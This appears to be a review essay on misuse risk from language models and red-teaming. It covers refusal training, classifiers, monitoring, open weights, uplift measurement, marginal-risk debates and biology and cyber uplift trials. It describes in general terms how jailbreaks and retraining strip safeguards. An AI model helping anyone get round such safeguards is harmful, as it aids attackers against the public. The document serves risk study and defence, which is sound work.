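# Misuse Risk from Language Models and the Case for Red-Teaming

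## Language models, their safeguards and the people who might misuse them

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which now also write software, summarise scientific papers and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Misuse means a person deliberately using a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, and harm that a model might do while acting on its own. In red-teaming, testers act as an adversary would to find harmful behaviour in a model. Developers do much of this before they release a model, hoping to find dangerous answers before someone with bad intentions does.

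### How a model learns, and how it learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, whenever the model predicts wrongly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the evidence up to December 2025. The resulting base model has learned a good deal of chemistry, biology and programming, among other things, and has not yet been trained to withhold any of it.

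Models learn to refuse requests in the second stage, post-training. Developers write sample conversations, including some in which the model declines a request, such as one for help with a biological weapon, and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, to steer the model toward the answers people preferred. Some developers have another AI system do part of the judging, based on written principles. Others add adversarial training, in which the model trains on requests that tricked earlier versions.

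All of this changes what a model tends to do but leaves most of its capabilities in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, states that safety training alters surface behaviour and that a modest amount of further training can undo it. Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without retraining it by using a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that evades its safeguards. Developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they are always behind whoever invents the next one. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

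A more thorough remedy would be to keep dangerous material out of the pre-training data altogether. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can protect a model against later harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, but legitimate users want that knowledge too.

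This difficulty is called dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a librarian might ask a model to check the code of the library's website for mistakes, and the model might find a flaw that would let a stranger read borrowers' addresses. The librarian could then repair the flaw, but a stranger with a copy of the code could ask the same question and get the same answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that such cases are common in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders both begin by finding the weakness. In biology, knowledge of how a pathogen works helps people make vaccines, but it could also help someone make the pathogen more dangerous. A model that sees only the request often cannot tell whether the person who sent it intends harm.

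### What surrounds the model in a product

Most people use language models only as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Safeguards around the model matter a great deal because refusal training, which works inside it, is easy to get past.

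The most prominent safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers, estimates how likely they are to contain something dangerous, and blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. A strict threshold produces many false positives, harmless requests that the classifier blocks, which in biology mostly affect working scientists, while a looser one lets more dangerous material through. Classifiers also slow down answers and can miss a harmful project if each request looks innocent on its own.

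Monitoring covers some of that gap. The developer looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a user who keeps returning to the same forbidden subject from new angles, and can close the account. This reduces users' privacy and may flag a researcher whose ordinary work looks odd to an outsider. Anthropic combines these measures in its Fable model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* describes how, when a safeguard detects a cybersecurity question, the product passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic also keeps Fable queries for 30 days to look for misuse.

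Developers can also limit who has access to a model. They can ask for proof of identity, block users in countries under sanctions, or release a new model first to a small group of vetted researchers. None of these measures is fully reliable. Location checks are easy to evade, and an identity check on an account's owner reveals little about who is using the account. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a politically motivated hacker who worked with stolen access keys.

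Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers combine several. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their misses are independent, only one request in a thousand gets through all three. If the same phrasings fool all three layers, one in ten still gets through. The Frontier Model Forum therefore asks for layers that fail independently, though independence is hard to verify. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts testing before release as a safeguard, alongside data filtering, post-training, monitoring and access control, because the test results inform the design of the others and the conditions of release.

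### Models behind a service and models anyone can download

Nearly everything in the preceding paragraphs assumes that the model runs on a company's computers, where the company can read, filter, log or refuse what passes between the customer and the model. If somebody finds a new jailbreak, the company can fix it for every user within days.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer's classifiers and monitoring either don't come with the download or can be deleted. Refusal training is part of the weights, but a user with some skill can train it away. The release is also permanent, because copies remain on private machines even if a hosting site takes the file down, although a takedown will deter casual users. Some companies also let customers retrain a hosted model, which also makes refusal training less reliable.

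The case for open weights is still strong. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so universities and smaller companies can study and adapt such models only if developers release the weights. People have used open weights to serve languages that the big developers neglect. A hospital or law office can run a model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Bengio and colleagues accept that these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

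It gets harder each year to say when a model is too weak to be useful for misuse. The same authors estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones. For someone who can run an open model and remove its refusals, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model only delays access to its capabilities by about a year. That delay has some value, particularly if defenders use it well, but its limits are why biosecurity specialists also emphasize barriers outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

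### Threat actors and the harms that dominate the debate

Threat actors are people or groups who might misuse a model, and analysts sort them by skill, resources and aim. A lone novice has an internet connection, little money and no relevant training. A trained individual might have a biology degree and access to a laboratory, or a few years' experience in network security. Criminal groups can pool skills and buy tools, and since they mostly want money, extortion suits their aims better than a biological attack. States have laboratories and salaried specialists, and can sustain long projects.

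Developers' safety policies concentrate on the lower end of this range. The Frontier Model Forum found that under most of them, developers assess whether a model would help people with limited expertise do what only experts could do before. Amazon's policy assumes a slightly more skilled user, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. The reasoning is based on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other resources, and novices have the most to gain. The policies generally contain little about elite state hackers, who may gain less from a model but can do more damage with what they gain. This looks like a real omission, at least in cyber operations. In one of Anthropic's cases, a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage used AI at every stage from scouting targets to sorting the stolen data.

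The tiers are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication no longer shows who is behind it, since individuals now run campaigns that a year earlier would have needed many skilled people. In biology, the purpose of the work can be unclear. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for dual-use work. The researchers were trained, and at least one case involved a military institution, yet an expert in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) conceded that nobody outside knows whether that research was meant for a weapon.

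Four kinds of harm take up most of the discussion: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the planning of violence. They are not the most common misuses. Fraud, fake intimate images and propaganda are far better documented than any attempt at a weapon. Severity explains the emphasis. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four tests for a risk that deserves special treatment:

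- the model makes things worse than existing tools such as search engines already do;
- the harm could be very large;
- a credible path leads to it;
- it could arrive suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

The British government's risk register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, which gives a sense of what "very large" means. An engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid could pass all four tests. Developers' policies usually group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A shooting or a stabbing falls well short of catastrophic scale, and developers tend to handle requests for help planning one under their ordinary content rules. But a novice needs far less help to carry out such an attack, so these smaller harms may be more likely.

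### How the concern arose

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages, but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company had in mind, which did not include weapons: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. The company released a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment, admitting that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the work. In May it moved to what it called staged release, publishing a mid-sized version and sharing the larger ones with selected partners, to give people time to study each step before the next. The full model's weights were public by the end of the year.

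OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the following months having more than 50 outside experts attack it, in fields that included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares an early version, which had minimal safety measures, with the version the company launched. Through deliberate probing, people could get the early version to produce content useful for planning attacks or violence. The launched version behaved much more safely in most cases, though OpenAI described its own safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle.

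In late 2023, developers began publishing policies that set capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which the developers promise stronger safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind acted on these promises, each releasing a model with extra protections against biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic described the step as a precaution because their tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models would help a novice build a weapon.

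By late 2026, leading developers had made such protections part of releasing their strongest models. Anthropic told The New York Times that its current models can do more complex scientific research than those it tested a year earlier, and that it had therefore restricted a wide range of dual-use questions in biology. Its Fable and Mythos models also have special cyber safeguards. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on either model in the period its investigators covered, which is encouraging, although they could count only the misuse they detected.

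People try to misuse language models, and this is no longer in dispute. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), by a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit, treats the point as settled by Anthropic's cases. But trying is far from succeeding, and an attacker who succeeds with a model's help might have succeeded without it. The case for worrying about misuse, and for red-teaming as an answer to it, therefore depends on whether models add substantially to what attackers can already do, whether red-teaming reduces whatever the models add, and what testing before release cannot show, however well it is done.

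## What uplift means and how the argument for misuse risk runs

Whether language models make attackers more dangerous depends on a comparison between two situations. In one, an attacker has a model along with everything else within reach, such as search engines, textbooks and knowledgeable friends. In the other, the same attacker has everything except the model. Uplift is the difference between the chances of success:

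**U = P(success with the model and existing resources) − P(success with existing resources alone)**

Statisticians call this comparison counterfactual because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a model. Researchers instead compare groups of similar people, some with a model and some without. They also have to decide who the attacker is, what counts as success and which resources already exist. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) made these choices in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, for a study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Their attacker has a little training, which for biological weapons means at least one college course in the life sciences but no completed degree. The existing resources are public tools, chiefly a search engine, and the scenarios all involve attacks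 meant to cause 100 casualties or more. The same model may have a different uplift if any of these choices changes.

Organisations do not agree on what "uplift" means either. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the British government's AI institute applies the word to bad actors doing harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. That is a different quantity, because a new version can be much better than the last and still add nothing for a person who could already do the job. U can also be negative, even though the word suggests improvement. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions could leave a novice worse off than a good textbook would.

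### Absolute and relative uplift

If a model raises someone's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the absolute uplift is 0.2 percentage points and the relative uplift is a factor of three. If it raises someone else's chance from 40% to 60%, the absolute uplift is 20 percentage points, a hundred times larger, but the relative uplift is only a factor of 1.5.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer the ratio. It has no units, so researchers can compare tasks that they score in different ways. The ratio is infinite for a person who had no chance of success without the model, and they treat that as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny, because the model has made a harmless person capable of harm. However, the ratio is infinite even if that person's chance with the model is only one in a billion. In a small experiment, an infinite ratio may mean only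 that nobody in the comparison group happened to succeed.

The absolute increase in risk is a better guide for decisions than the relative increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with heart attacks and shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

A model can also help without making any single attempt more likely to work. It might halve the time an attack takes, or let one person do the work of ten. A 2025 report from the non-profit SaferAI, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues), distinguishes three kinds of uplift in cyberattacks. Efficacy uplift is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, volume uplift is a larger number of attacks, and target uplift is the ability to go after bigger or better-defended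 victims. The formula above covers only efficacy, unless the definition of success includes a deadline and a budget. If the deadline is six months, for example, a project that takes a year is certain to fail, but a model that cuts it to five months gives it a chance of success.

### Capability and harmful output

A model's capability is the most that anyone can get it to do. Harmful output is a dangerous answer that it actually gives. A model can have a dangerous capability and give a dangerous answer without providing any uplift, for instance if the answer only repeats an encyclopaedia article. Uplift can also come from output that looks harmless. A fraudster may benefit most from a polite, well-spelled email about an unpaid invoice.

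Red-teaming by itself therefore reveals little about uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that exercises usually end as soon as harmful content appears, before testers find out whether anyone could use it, and that testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. A dangerous answer is a reason to look further and may be worth fixing in itself, but establishing uplift still requires comparing what people can do with the model and without it.

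The Amazon study shows that the measures can give very different results. Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade attack plans that people wrote with and without a model. Some of the model-assisted plans contained expert-quality instructions, yet the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. They also measured writing a plan from scratch and revising an existing one separately, since a model might help with one and not the other. Both measures cover only written plans, and someone with a good plan would still have to produce the weapon.

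### From uplift to expected harm

Uplift describes one attempt. To estimate what it means for society, analysts multiply three quantities:

**Expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success**

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) take this equation from older industries such as nuclear power. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and how often each one tries. They estimate every factor first without AI and then with it.

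This example uses invented numbers to show how the factors interact. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain attack once each, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. A model then raises that chance to 0.3%. Later, people learn that the attack has become easier, and the number who try it doubles.

| Situation | Attempters | Chance for each | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
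| No model | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| Model, same attempters | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 | 95% |
| Model, twice the attempters | 2,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 99.8% |

(The last column assumes that the attempts are independent.)

With the model, 997 of every 1,000 attempters still fail, so someone who watched a few of them would conclude that the model was useless. But if each success killed 1,000 people, the expected death toll would rise from 1,000 to 3,000. An absolute uplift of 0.2 percentage points is a disaster when the harm is mass killing, even though nobody would care about it for a nuisance such as defacing a website.

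The change would be hard to detect in an experiment. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing a 0.1% chance of success from a 0.3% chance. They need fewer people if they study easier tasks, or single steps of a harder one, but then they have to infer the chance of success for the whole attack.

The last row of the table has 3,000 more expected deaths than the second, although U is the same in both. Experimenters recruit people and tell them to try, so their results can't show how many people would have tried on their own. A model might increase that number just by making a project look feasible, even to people who would then fail at it.

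### The argument in five premises

People who warn about misuse, and people who dismiss the warnings, often have different parts of one argument in mind. Laid out in full, it has five premises:

1. Language models have knowledge or skill that is useful for causing grave harm.
2. People with bad intentions can get it out of them.
3. It exceeds what those people could get elsewhere.
4. Lack of it is what now stops them.
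5. Such people exist.

If all five are true, models increase expected harm by an amount that depends on the degree to which each is true. They also have to be true of the same people and the same kind of attack. For example, a trained virologist might easily get useful answers from a model without needing any of them, while an angry teenager who needs them all might not know what to ask.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A test question describes the problem neatly, whereas a person at a laboratory bench has to notice which detail matters. This is a good reason to doubt that high scores translate directly into successful attacks, but not that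 the model has the knowledge.

The second premise, that users can get the information out of the model, is the one red-teaming mainly concerns. Determined people can get around refusals with jailbreaks or retrained open-weight models. Even without safeguards, though, the user has to ask the right questions and recognise a wrong answer. Novices, who have the most to learn, are bad at both.

### "It is already on the internet"

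Most sceptics attack the third premise. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the sceptics' case most carefully in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The paper concerns open-weight models, but much of its reasoning applies to any model. Language models can produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people can also find such information through a web search. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want analysts to estimate marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds for society compared with older technology or some other baseline.

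Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing whether open models increase the risk of misuse. An analyst should name the threat and the attacker, establish how large the risk already is, describe the existing defences, present evidence that models add to the risk, assess how easily new defences could be built, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The gaps did not make those six studies wrong, but none of them was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

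The same steps can also reveal a considerable marginal risk. The paper found one for fake sexual images, because people without any skill could now make them of specific individuals. It found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, since hackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the new ones too. But that was in February 2024, when the researchers knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in such a search with an open model. Given Anthropic's more recent cases, in which attackers used AI throughout their operations, it would be unwise to assume that the risk is still low with current models.

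Information can be public and still be hard to use, which is the usual reply to the objection that it is already on the internet. Someone has to find the right document among many wrong ones, understand it and adapt it to a situation that its author never considered. Bengio and colleagues note that models let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than searching alone does, and that some models can give advice by voice or video while a person works. Sceptics are right that many alarming answers add nothing to what is already public, but their argument is weaker when they conclude that a model's guidance in using that information adds nothing either.

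A separate dispute concerns the baseline. A developer can compare a new model with the world before modern AI, or with a world that already contains its competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. If every developer uses the second, each release can look safe while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if each new model raises the existing risk by 10%, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6, although no developer ever reports more than a 10% increase. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that the concept of marginal risk has become an excuse for taking unacceptable risks.

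Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety policies took competitors' models into account. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Williams and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

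They also offer an analogy from law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five liable.

The critics make a persuasive case against careless choices of baseline, but not against counterfactual comparison itself. The baseline without AI is needed to judge whether language models as a whole have made attackers more dangerous, and anyone deciding whether to release one more model also needs a baseline that includes existing models. It is misleading for a developer to measure only what its new model adds and present the result as the effect of language models as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, argues that fixed historical baselines also have a drawback, because they could hold back a careful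 developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

### Hands and materials

Even if a model offers more help than the internet does, the extra help may be of no use, because making a biological or chemical weapon also takes equipment, hands-on skill and materials that the law often restricts. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that access to information may not be a major barrier at all. The case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, gives them some support. The sect had money and scientists with graduate degrees, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

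Suppose an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the attacker has a one in four chance at each. The chance of completing the attack is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. If a model raises the chance at one step to three in four, the chance of completing the attack triples to about 0.3%, as in the earlier example, even though the model doesn't help with the other four steps.

But if the attacker cannot get a crucial material, the total chance of success is zero however much the model helps elsewhere. And if the attacker was already 90% likely to manage a step, perfect advice on it can raise the total by only about a ninth. The claim "Lack of knowledge is what stops them" is therefore too crude. The argument holds only if models help substantially with at least one difficult step and no other step is close to impossible.

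People most often name hands-on skill as the difficult step. Specialists call much of it tacit knowledge, which people normally acquire by practice, such as recognizing that a cell culture looks wrong. It may be less tacit than the name implies, since Bengio and colleagues report that models can supply some kinds of it, and o3's score on laboratory troubleshooting suggests the same. A person who can describe a failed experiment and get a good diagnosis may need fewer years of practice. The model still can't do the physical work, and it is hard to tell from written tests how much of the barrier remains. Buying equipment and regulated materials is a more solid obstacle, partly because governments and suppliers can strengthen it without help from AI companies.

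### Why cyberattacks are different

The fourth premise applies differently to computer crime. A biologist's instructions have no effect until someone carries them out in a laboratory, but an attack on a computer network consists of commands and code, which a model can write and, with the right tools, also run. If a command fails, the model can read the error message and try again. The attacker does not have to learn anything and needs only a computer and an account.

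A would-be hacker may be held back by a lack of skill, or only by a lack of time and staff. A model can make up for both, which changes what researchers have to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, people with a model, and the model alone. The third condition shows whether the person contributed anything. A strong result for the model alone would mean a good written answer in a biology study, but it could mean a completed attack in a cyber study.

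A criminal may also face good defences, and one who breaks in still has to turn stolen data into money without getting caught. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack step by step and estimated that the AI of 2025 had increased the expected damage in seven of them. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, and no single factor dominated. These estimates come from a few specialists and from language models standing in for specialists, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The estimates are more useful for showing that a study of success rates alone would miss a good part of the effect. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that, so far, AI has mostly made existing methods of attack faster and larger in scale.

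### How many people would try

The fifth premise is not trivial. Murderous people plainly exist, but very few of them want to kill thousands of strangers, and those who do usually use guns and explosives. If only a handful of people in the world would attempt a biological attack, even a large uplift would apply to very few attempts.

The historical record supports this up to a point. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is looser than one might expect. No biological attack in the past 25 years has killed 1,000 people. If such attacks happened at random at an average rate of 12 per century, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 25 years. The record also dates almost entirely from before capable models. It reflects how rare both the intent and the ability to carry out such attacks have been,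 so a tool that spread the ability would make attacks more likely even if no one became more malicious. Some people who wanted to do great harm may never have tried because they knew they would fail.

The premise needs no such defence for cyberattacks, because many people want money. Each attack usually does less damage, so the risk comes from a large number of attempts rather than from a rare catastrophe.

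### Defenders have the models too

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because models also help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include new defences as a step in their framework. They expect defenders of computer systems to benefit in particular, because defenders have better access to those systems than attackers do.

The formula's definition of uplift leaves out all this because it compares an attacker with and without a model while everyone else stays the same. Measuring the net effect on society would require comparing a world where both sides have models with one where neither does, and no experiment can do that.

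Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives two reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage, at least at first. They need to find only one flaw, while defenders must guard against all of them. They can also tolerate an unreliable tool, since a failed attempt often does them little harm, whereas a power company cannot use an unreliable tool on its control systems. But a flaw that a defender repairs stays repaired, so defenders who work through their software systematically could eventually gain the advantage. Defenders are worse placed in biology, because a vaccine has to pass trials and be given to people, and an epidemic keeps spreading in the meantime. It seems safest to assume that defenders' gains will be large but will come late, which makes the timing of a model's release important.

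### Novices and experts

Specialists disagree about whether the help a model could give a complete beginner is more worrying than the help it could give a trained scientist. The answer determines whom researchers recruit for their studies and where developers set their thresholds.

The main argument for watching novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million people contains 300 such people, while a profession of 200,000 trained biologists contains, on average, 0.2. Experts also have less to gain from a model, because they already know much of what it could teach them.

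People who would rather measure how much models help experts reply that expertise makes a model more useful. Experts know what to ask, they notice mistakes, and many have a laboratory. They will probably benefit from each improvement in models before novices do, so a warning based on novices' success may come too late. Some past attackers were also experts. The FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

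A model could add about as much risk through novices as through experts. If it raises the 300 novices' chance of success tenfold, from 0.001% to 0.01%, and doubles the experts' chance, from 10% to 20%, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.027 among novices and by 0.020 among experts. A slight change in any of these guesses would reverse which group adds more risk, and so would the plausible assumption that an expert's attack kills more people. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, which is a reason to study both groups.

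The two labels also leave out most of the people in between. A person with a biology degree who is stuck on one procedure may gain more from a model than a beginner or a professor would, because a single answer could remove the only remaining obstacle. Gupta and colleagues' measure of help with revising a plan is closer to that situation than their measure of help with starting one, though the participants in their study had little training. Zhang would describe attackers by six attributes instead of one: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A group of beginners with enough money and time can hire people with the skills it lacks. At the upper end, Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

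The distinction between novices and experts is starting to matter less in cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues found no consistent tendency for AI to help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. A novice directing a capable model can run an operation that once required a team, and an expert directing many copies of it can run several at once. AI mostly increases the novice's chance of success and the expert's number of attacks, so a study that measured only one of these could reach the wrong conclusion about who benefited.

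## The evidence that models add to what attackers can do

The first sizeable experiments on whether large language models (LLMs) help attackers came out in early 2024, and both concerned biological weapons. For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students looked for information needed to create a biological threat, some using only the internet and others also using GPT-4. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics disputed a correction that changed which results counted as statistically significant. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an attack-planning exercise from which RAND concluded that the models of the time did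 not measurably change the risk. A forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, presented both results as evidence of no effect, but studies of this size can easily miss one. The models they tested are also long out of date.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence on hands-on work, from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, half of them in the biological sciences. The researchers gave them five tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

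Researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and received no training except in laboratory safety. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, which may be more than an ordinary customer could get from them.

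The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), against 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so the measured uplift was slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points. The P value was 0.759, which means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about three times in four.

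But nine completions are very few to base a conclusion on. Two more in the model group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more, assuming that 18.8% would finish with the internet and 40.4% with models. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% with models. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant a rate of about 17%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement but not against a doubling.

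The individual tasks provide more data, and their results are more favorable to the models. In cell culture, 53 of 77 people succeeded with models and 42 of 76 without (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because the steps follow one another and a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead.

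In a statistical model of this partial progress, the probability that access to language models helped even slightly was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that a novice with models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

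One reason the models didn't help more is that they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, though they gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped.

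The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy anything, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not study outside the sessions and had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and tools make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

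### Written problems

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). They gave 57 biology novices problems from eight tests relevant to biosecurity and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some problems were multiple-choice questions and others required programming. Novices with models could consult several and compare the answers.

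Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. That is still a big improvement, although people with models got more than four problems in five wrong. The marking was strict, as several tests required them to pick out every true statement in a list.

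Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, falling short only on molecular biology. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. The comparison was not quite fair, because the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

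The models often did better without the novices. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so that result is hard to interpret.

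Models did not help novices on one problem, a long virology exercise. Novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers had given everyone the key paper, and they suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding it. If they are right, sceptics can fairly say that the knowledge was already public, but most of the novices in the other tests could not find or use such knowledge by themselves. The result is less reliable because the instructions left something out and the models sometimes refused to help.

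In the same study, 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. The researchers took this figure mostly from free-text comments, which they had language models classify. Some participants may have had difficulties they did not think worth mentioning, and a test question with no stated bad purpose may not trigger a refusal. The finding suggests that safeguards in 2025 rarely got in the way of this kind of work, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen to someone who asked for help with a weapon.

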